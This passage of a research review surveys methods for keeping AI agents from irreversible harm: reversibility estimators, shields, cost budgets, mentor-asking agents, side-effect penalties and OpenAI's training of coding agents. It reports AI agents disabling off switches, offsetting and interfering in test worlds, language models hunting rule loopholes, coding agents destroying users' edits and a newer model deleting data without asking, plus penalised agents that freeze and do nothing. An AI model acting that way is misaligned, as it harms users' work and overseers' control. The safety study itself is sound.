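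The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

An agent can learn from accidents that happened to others if somebody recorded them. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a model on unlabeled recordings to estimate the probability that one event came before another. In a household robot's records, a door may go from open to closed about as often as from closed to open, so the estimate is near 0.5. An intact plate always comes before its broken pieces, so the estimate is near 1, which suggests that something irreversible happened in between.

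According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, the estimator can learn alongside the agent or from old data. The estimator improved agents' performance on several tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there.

*Learning to Undo* criticizes two of the method's design choices. The method compares only events within a fixed time window, so it can misjudge actions that take a long time to reverse. It also uses a single cut-off for every situation, which someone has to adjust for each new environment.

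Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, instead give each state a number $h(s)$ that tends to rise as time passes. One version of their method picks the function $h$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t))^2\right]$$

The first term favors a function that rises over time, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the changes small. If a share $a$ of all moves between two states goes from the first to the second, the best difference between their values is $(2a-1)/(2\lambda)$. This difference is zero when moves are equally common in both directions and reaches its maximum, $1/(2\lambda)$, when all moves go from the first state to the second.

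Rahaman and colleagues let an agent wander at random around a grid of 49 squares, where it destroyed any vase it stepped on. The value of $h$ stayed flat between breakages but jumped by a similar amount each time a vase broke. So $h$ reflected how much damage the agent had done, which the reachability of the earlier state doesn't show.

When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, $h$ partly tracked the clock, so every step looked slightly irreversible. The same could happen with a model trained on a company's server logs, which are full of timestamps. The choice of recordings also matters. In recordings of a workshop that repairs pottery, for example, broken bowls would come before whole ones. Rahaman and colleagues avoid this problem by using an agent that acts at random, but such an agent rarely reaches the more complicated parts of an environment.

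### Rules and budgets

If engineers already know what must never happen, they can use **shielding**. A shield is a program with a formal specification of the forbidden states and a model of how the world responds to actions. It blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, including an action that would make such a state unavoidable later.

For example, suppose a laboratory agent must never let a sample go above 80°C, and the sample can warm by another 10 degrees after the heater goes off. If the heater is still on at 75°C, switching it off may be too late to keep the sample below the limit. The shield works backward from 80°C and switches the heater off at 70°C, the last point at which doing so is sure to work.

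A shield can protect the agent from the first step of training because the shield relies on a model of the environment instead of learning by trial. In the Heaven and Hell example, the model would specify which world the agent was in. But the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the laboratory has a second heater that the model leaves out, the sample can still overheat. A shield for a coding agent would allow it to delete a production disk if the model listed that disk as a test disk.

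**Constrained Markov decision processes** set a budget for harm, which is a weaker requirement than forbidding it. Each action has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the cap. Because the cap applies to an average, it can permit a rare disaster. Suppose the cap is 1 per run. A policy that costs 2 in every run breaks it. A policy that costs nothing in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 in the remaining one has an average cost of exactly 1, so it complies. The cap therefore rules out a steady nuisance and allows the loss of a database.

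Designers can assign a cost of 1 to each irreversible loss and 0 to everything else, so that the cap limits the expected number of such losses. With a cap of 0.001 per run, an agent that does 10,000 runs may still cause 10 of them. Designers can also cap the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. In the example, that average is 100, so the policy with the rare disaster would exceed the cap. With either cap, the agent still needs to know which actions carry the risk.

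A learner that doesn't know the safety costs of its actions in advance needs further help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that are guaranteed to satisfy constraints the agent doesn't know at first. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy that is safe by some margin, that someone resets the agent periodically, and that it observes the safety costs. An agent working on a live system may have none of these.

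### Asking a mentor

An agent doesn't have to find out which actions are safe by trying them if it can ask someone who knows. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

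Mentee judges actions by their average result across the worlds it considers possible, so it might still try a dangerous action that looks good on average. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a more careful agent. It collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold, then judges each action by its worst expected result among them. If Hell is one of these models, the untried action is worth 0 and the familiar one 0.5, so the agent sticks with the familiar one. If the mentor tries the new action and does well, the agent drops Hell and can use the action too.

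Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before, even if its designers never thought to list that event. The agent also comes to perform at least as well as a human mentor, while asking the mentor for help less and less often. However, the proof assumes that the agent's set of models includes a true model of the world, and the agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run in full.

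Plaut and colleagues studied how often an agent would have to ask. At each step $t$, their agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor what to do. The chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step is $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$, so the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

A low average risk per step isn't enough, because the chances of surviving each step multiply. An agent with a 0.01% risk at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total risk over the whole run to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help on a share of steps that falls toward zero.

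They first show that no agent can achieve both in general. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't infer which one from other sections. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times over a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. If each wrong guess adds an average risk of catastrophe of 0.0025%, about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a mentor who knows the safe action in every section faces no risk.

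The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The other is local generalization, which means that advice from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, if $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, some constant $L$ satisfies

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

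for all situations $x$ and $x'$. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choice. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If even that one is too different, the agent asks. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong predictions, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

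Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to an agent that must also earn rewards in a world it can permanently damage, without resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This avoids the leniency of asymptotic optimality, because an agent that falls into Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven is charged for every later step. They prove that both the shortfall in reward and the number of requests grow no faster than about

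$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Since the exponent is below 1, the average shortfall and the share of steps with a request both fall toward zero. But they can fall very slowly. The table ignores the constants in the bound.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a request in a run of one million | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
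|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion steps |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ steps |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ steps |

These are upper limits, and an agent might ask less often in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of examples collected in advance would greatly reduce the number of requests. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect measurements of how similar two situations are. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

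Measuring similarity would be particularly hard for a language-model agent. Two requests to delete a disk may differ by one character in the disk's name, while one destroys test data and the other a company's bookings. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with medical images. If the risk of cancer jumped once a spot was larger than 3 mm, a description that treated size as an ordinary number would wrongly place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together. Plaut and colleagues say a better description would place these spots far apart. For the two disks, a better description would have to include which one holds live data, which the PocketOS agent got wrong.

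A deployed language model also doesn't usually update its parameters after each answer from the mentor. To ask for help less often over time, it would need to store those answers elsewhere, such as in a list of approved actions.

Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which treats any unrecognized tool as irreversible, is a much simpler test of unfamiliarity. It needs no measure of similarity, but it can't detect when a familiar tool is about to act on an unfamiliar target.

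## Do penalties on side effects prevent irreversible actions?

A side-effect penalty can give an agent a reason to avoid needless irreversible actions, but it doesn't block them. Most of the evidence for it comes from small simulated worlds. Designers subtract the penalty from the agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. The penalty is meant for damage that even a perfectly trained agent would do because its reward leaves something out, while safe exploration deals with mistakes during learning.

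Krakovna and colleagues write the penalized reward as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the designers compare it with. The function $d$ measures how far the state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how much the deviation counts. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions because a large enough reward can outweigh it when the task requires an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

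*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed an early version of this penalty for much more powerful systems. The AI's score is its performance on the task minus a weight $\mu$ times its impact, measured against a world in which nobody ever switched it on. One measure of impact tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI loses points if its presence makes any combination of their values more or less likely. It could hardly take over the world without changing some of these quantities, but it could delete one company's database without noticeably affecting any of them.

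### Two measures of lost options

Later researchers measured impact by the options an action removes. The simplest such measure is $1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$, where $R$ is the reachability defined earlier. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, large or small.

Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem on a grid where a box blocks the agent's way. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore receive the full penalty, so the agent took the quicker route and pushed the box into the corner.

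**Relative reachability** looks at every state in the set $S$ and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and taking the maximum with zero counts only losses of reachability. Pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, so with this measure the agent took the longer route.

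A small example shows how $\beta$ works. An agent at A has to reach B. It can move there directly in one step, which breaks a vase, or go through C in two steps, which doesn't. Reaching B gives a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 1, so the direct route totals 9 and the detour 8, and without a penalty the agent takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

This world has six states, because the agent can be in three places and the vase can be intact or broken. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach all six. Afterwards it can reach only the three in which the vase is broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the direct move therefore costs $3/6 = 0.5$ on the relative reachability measure, and the detour costs nothing. The agent goes round the vase if

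$$9 - 0.5\beta < 8, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \beta > 2$$

**Attainable utility preservation** replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_N$ that have nothing to do with its task. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays for changing how well it could. Its reward becomes

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

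Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the maximum discounted reward of type $i$ that the agent could expect to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. Dividing by the sum in the denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the vase example, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is intact, and another gives 1 for every step a lamp is lit. If the agent does nothing, each goal has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so the fraction is again 0.5 and the agent goes around the vase when $\lambda > 2$. If the lamp were the only auxiliary goal, the agent would break the vase at every value of $\lambda$.

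Both measures penalize the agent at the moment it acts, so they can deter even a myopic agent, which otherwise gives lost options too little weight. But an agent that looks only one step ahead never takes the safe detour, because its first step lowers the agent's score by 1 and brings no reward. The agent breaks the vase if $\beta$ is below 18 and stands still if $\beta$ is above 18, so a large enough penalty still prevents the harm.

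Relative reachability also distinguishes poorly between large losses. Suppose the world contains ten vases. Breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, and breaking the second removes half of the rest. The total penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for all ten. If a task requires an agent to break nine vases, the penalty gives it almost no reason to spare the tenth.

### Which baseline?

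An agent that compares the world with the wrong baseline may behave strangely to reduce its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on two conveyor belts.

The first belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly if it takes the sushi off the belt or leaves it there. Once the customer eats the sushi, no state that includes it can be reached. An agent whose penalty compares the present with the starting state is penalized for this loss, so it takes the sushi off the belt. Blocking a change that somebody else is making is called **interference**.

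The second belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline and intact in reality. The penalty applies to that difference at every step, so the agent earns its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing the result it was supposed to achieve is called **offsetting**.

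The table shows how an agent with discounted relative reachability ($\gamma_r = 0.99$) behaved with each baseline.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, $s_0$ | The world when the agent began | Takes the sushi | Keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction, $s_t^{(0)}$ | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back |
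| Stepwise inaction, $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe |

The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, avoids offsetting because it penalizes the agent for each action only once. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the inaction baseline also worked on the vase belt, because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty to offset.

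The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it did nothing after the drop, and what would happen if it had never dropped the vase. The penalty is based on the difference between the two predictions.

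Rollouts also change the penalty for disabling an off switch. In a test by Turner and colleagues, a simulated agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables its off switch. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch at once preserves 250 points on an auxiliary goal of staying on. Waiting one step preserves 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. Comparing single actions therefore gives a penalty of 1, while a rollout that continues until the shutdown gives a penalty close to 250.

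It also matters whether the penalty counts gains in the agent's options or only losses. An agent that is off can't reach anything, so disabling its off switch increases its options, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they counted changes in either direction. However, penalizing changes in both directions also discourages improvements.

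Attainable utility preservation with rollouts passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, including the off-switch, offsetting and interference tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and offsetting tests, but the version tested used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass with their design choices.

### Penalties based on future tasks

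Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both assume that lost options matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why they matter, which is that people may want to use the same environment for something else later. Their method gives the agent an extra reward for keeping later tasks possible:

$$\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

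$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to complete that task from state $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that. The experiments treat reaching each possible state as an equally likely future task. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, this method would be the same as rewarding reversibility, as the reset methods do.

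This reward alone leads to interference. Under the paper's definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if it could gain by departing from the default course of action even without the reward for its current task. For example, a world might change irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent keeps preventing the change. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent prevents it unless future tasks that need the new state are at least 100 times as likely as those that need the old one.

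The remedy is to replace $N_i(s)$ with the larger of $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(s')$, where $s'$ is the state the default would have produced. The agent then gets no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this change removes the incentive to interfere when nothing in the world is random. In that case, the modified penalty also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which strengthens the case for that older measure.

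The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run. In the last two columns, the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls to reach the coins sooner.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box trapped | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
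| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding a return to the starting state fails in the coin tasks because the first coin disappears when the agent collects it. The agent can then no longer return to that state, so it loses no reward by causing further side effects. The exact future-task method worked but ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle that task, but its estimates were worse, and it still broke the vase in about one run in eight.

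The 2020 paper also reversed the earlier advice on baselines. In its main example, an agent has to open a door to leave the house for the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with a rollout, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the vase is intact, so the agent closes the door.

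The same thing could happen on a server. Suppose an agent has to pause nightly backups before it can move a database. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for the pause and then has no reason to turn the backups on again. A penalty on changes in either direction would even penalize it for turning them back on.

Offsetting can be useful, as when the agent closes the door, or harmful, as when it puts the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to separate the two. If the agent earns points for as long as the vase is off the belt, and not just for lifting it, it no longer gains by putting it back. The designer must then describe the result the task should produce, which is easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone. The question isn't settled, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate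 Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline.

### Tests in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for creating some patterns and removing others. Green patterns are fragile and don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

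Wainwright and Eckersley first tried penalizing the agent for each cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty gave the best compromise, though safety was still poor, and with larger penalties the agents tended to do nothing. Some levels contain "spawners" that keep producing new cells at random. In those levels, the penalty encouraged the agent to destroy the spawners, because this kept the grid closer to its starting state.

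*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal that no person had designed. A neural network trained on views of the grid from 100,000 random steps learned to summarize each view as one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the results with those of the same training method without a penalty.

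| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create patterns near spawners | 11% higher | 39% as many |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the reward, and Turner and colleagues suspect this was because it also helped the agent learn. The simpler penalty for every changed cell often reduced side effects more when only the agent was changing the world, but near spawners the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

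This is the strongest result for these methods outside tiny grids, but the agent still causes 39% as many side effects. That would be a great improvement if each one were a scratched table, but if each were a lost database, the operator would still need another way to prevent the rest. Turner and colleagues also note that the agent can make damaging mistakes during training, before it has learned from the penalty.

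### Obstacles to using the penalties

The effect of a penalty depends on which states or goals the designer includes. An agent with only the lamp as an auxiliary goal ignores the vase, and relative reachability gives a state with an intact customer database no more weight than one with an intact scratch file. The best reply to this concern is that many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every plan that needs a clean factory floor. In the 2019 grid tests, five randomly generated goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the box, and in SafeLife one was enough to help.

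However, using four or eight goals in SafeLife gave worse results than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. Such weights would help with the database, but somebody would again have to tell the agent what matters.

**Setting $\beta$** is difficult because one value has to suit many tasks. In the vase example, the agent needs a $\beta$ above 2. Suppose the same agent also has to make an omelette, which earns a net reward of 0.8 before the side-effect penalty, and breaking the eggs scores 0.5 on the side-effect measure. The agent will cook only if $\beta$ is below 1.6, so no single value makes it both take the safe route and make the omelette.

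Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this and thought it unsafe. An operator could lower the penalty weight a million times while the agent did nothing, and the next reduction might skip useful behavior and make the agent dangerous. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$ but stopped moving at higher values, so there can also be little room to raise the weight before the agent becomes useless.

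Some useful tasks also need a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine aiming a laser at an asteroid on its way to Earth, which a low-impact AI would not do. They split the job between two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. A follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, points out that the first AI could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if the second AI is off and does something else if it is on. Since the second AI is in fact on, nothing in the first AI's objective limits what the robot does.

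**Harm that leaves options intact** may go unpenalized. An agent that emails a patient's records to a stranger can still do everything it could do before. Relative reachability penalizes the leak only if the state description includes what the stranger knows. A six-hour outage also incurs no penalty at $\gamma_r = 1$, because the service comes back. A smaller $\gamma_r$ penalizes the delay, but the penalty is the same however urgently people need the service. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals don't reflect.

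One reply is to list the parts of the outside world that matter. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists them in a contract, including financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes one of them compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely reverse the change within agreed limits on time and cost. This covers the email, but it doesn't protect things that nobody thought to list, which side-effect penalties were originally meant to do.

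Relative reachability in its exact form takes a lot of computation because it considers every pair of states. A system described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and $10^{18}$ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a sample of representative states, and attainable utility preservation needs only one estimate per auxiliary goal. These shortcuts make the calculation possible, but a learned estimate can be wrong about the irreversible actions the penalty is meant to prevent.

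The baseline also requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. A researcher can find out by rerunning a simulation without it, but a company can't rerun real events. The comparison is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person break the vase in those cases and keep it intact in all the others, so it must compare its effects with what the person was about to do on that occasion. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how an agent could do that outside a simulation.

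It may not even be clear what "doing nothing" means. If an agent is driving on a winding road, letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. With that crash as the baseline, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but then the designer needs to define a suitable default for each kind of task. Similarly, if an agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping may be the most damaging thing it can do.

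### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have started to apply these ideas to language-model agents, but have published little work on this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on such agents has mostly examined side effects in evaluations, which test whether a model takes or recognizes risky actions. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), for example, tests agents on tasks in which just reading something can remove a change that the agent will need later.

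Some experiments penalize a harm that researchers name in advance, which is easier than measuring lost options in general. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents from different teams do each other favors, some of which can damage the work of a team that isn't present. A penalty on such damage cut the rate of harm among these risky favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favors instead of 77.5%. Automatic feedback about errors caused by an earlier favor seemed to work better, because agents could keep helping and choose safer ways to do it.

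A heavier penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had language models search for loopholes in sets of rules and varied the points they lost for bad outcomes, in one setting multiplying the losses by 20. Heavier losses narrowed or slowed the search, but the models kept looking for loopholes.

A more direct descendant of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other models, which makes the penalty practical for language-model agents. A main model proposes actions, or receives a fixed list of them, and gives each a usefulness score $U(s,a)$. Several weaker models, the overseers, give their own scores $q_i(s,a)$. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

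$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $a_0$ is a cautious default action. After each step, the system adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at that step, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The operator no longer has to guess the right weight. If the default action is always harmless and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, the average harm eventually falls to $\alpha$ or below.

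Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. At each step the game offers about five moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored how useful each move was and, in separate calls, judged whether it broke ethical rules. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The results are for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

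| Setting | Rate of violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths without lowering the reward. The strictest target reduced the reward by about a quarter. In a test with coding agents, the method kept the rate of harmful results close to the operator's target.

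The penalty reflects irreversibility only if the overseers consider it when scoring actions. If they give deleting a database nearly the same score as the default action, the penalty is close to zero. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, also rises only after harm occurs. It started at zero in the games, so the penalty gave no protection before the first violation. With a 5% target and $\eta = 0.1$, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel that increase. This is a reasonable way to limit lies in a game, where the operator can tolerate a few. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions.

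## Can a language model be trained not to take destructive actions?

Training can make a language model less likely to take destructive actions, but no published result shows that it removes the risk. The gains are clearest in situations that resemble the training, and a newer model is sometimes worse than its predecessor. Many of the figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own GPT models. Two independent studies found that agents often act when they should stop, sometimes after noticing the reason to stop.

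### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

A side-effect penalty is meant to cover every kind of needless change, but OpenAI trained its coding agent, Codex, against one kind of harm the company had already seen. When users edited files that Codex models were working on, the models became more likely to attempt destructive actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent was rewarded if it didn't revert them. Suppose the agent is renaming a function in ten files when the user changes a line in one of them. The command `git reset --hard` would give the agent a clean copy to work on but destroy the user's line. The extra reward gives the agent a reason to preserve that line, which a reward only for finishing the task would not. Because the designers know which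 edits the simulated user made, they can check whether those edits survive and don't need a general measure of impact.

OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program, so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four successive models, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Perfect reversion | Keeping the user's work |
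|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The last two columns come from a harder test. After a long session, the agent has to undo its own changes without touching the user's, so it must know who changed what.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI trained with the simulated user, did much better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on the harder one. It had learned to leave edits alone while building something, but this apparently didn't carry over to a task that required it to remove things. OpenAI also trained its agents on the cleanup task itself, with simulated user work to protect, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for perfect reversion. The score for preserving the user's work rose much less, from 0.53 to 0.57. These scores compare different models, so we can't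 separate the effect of this training from GPT-5.5's other improvements.

The scores on the first test don't measure training alone either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. Sol's lower score may reflect the missing instructions more than any weakness in its training.

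OpenAI also reported how often each model both avoided overwriting anything and completed the task correctly. This second measure is needed because an agent that did nothing would score 1.00 for avoidance. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on it. Sol therefore left the user's work intact but failed the task in about 39% of the tests.

### Training an agent to ask first

OpenAI also trains its models to ask for confirmation before taking risky actions when they operate a computer on a user's behalf. A written policy in the model's instructions lists the actions that need confirmation. OpenAI can change this policy without retraining the model, and outside developers can write their own.

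OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 1.00 for asking before financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communications and 0.94 for a general category. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.93. These scores are higher than those for protecting users' files, probably because a payment is easier to recognize. A "Pay now" button does much the same thing in every shop, whereas the effect of a delete command depends on whose files are in the folder.

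With a score of 0.98, the model still failed about one test in fifty. A model could also score well by asking about everything, which would soon annoy its users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a separate test for unnecessary requests, but OpenAI uses it to study how well a monitor can detect them.

Training an agent to ask for confirmation helps only if the agent recognizes that an action is risky. The PocketOS agent guessed that it was deleting test data. An agent with that belief might not ask, even if it had learned to confirm every deletion of live data.

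### A newer model that overstepped more often

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimated how Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. Researchers cut off records of earlier coding sessions partway through and had Sol continue from there. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so Sol's commands couldn't damage real systems. A monitoring model then rated Sol's behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 applies only when the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

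Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff began using the model. The absolute rate was still low, and OpenAI observed no level 4 actions.

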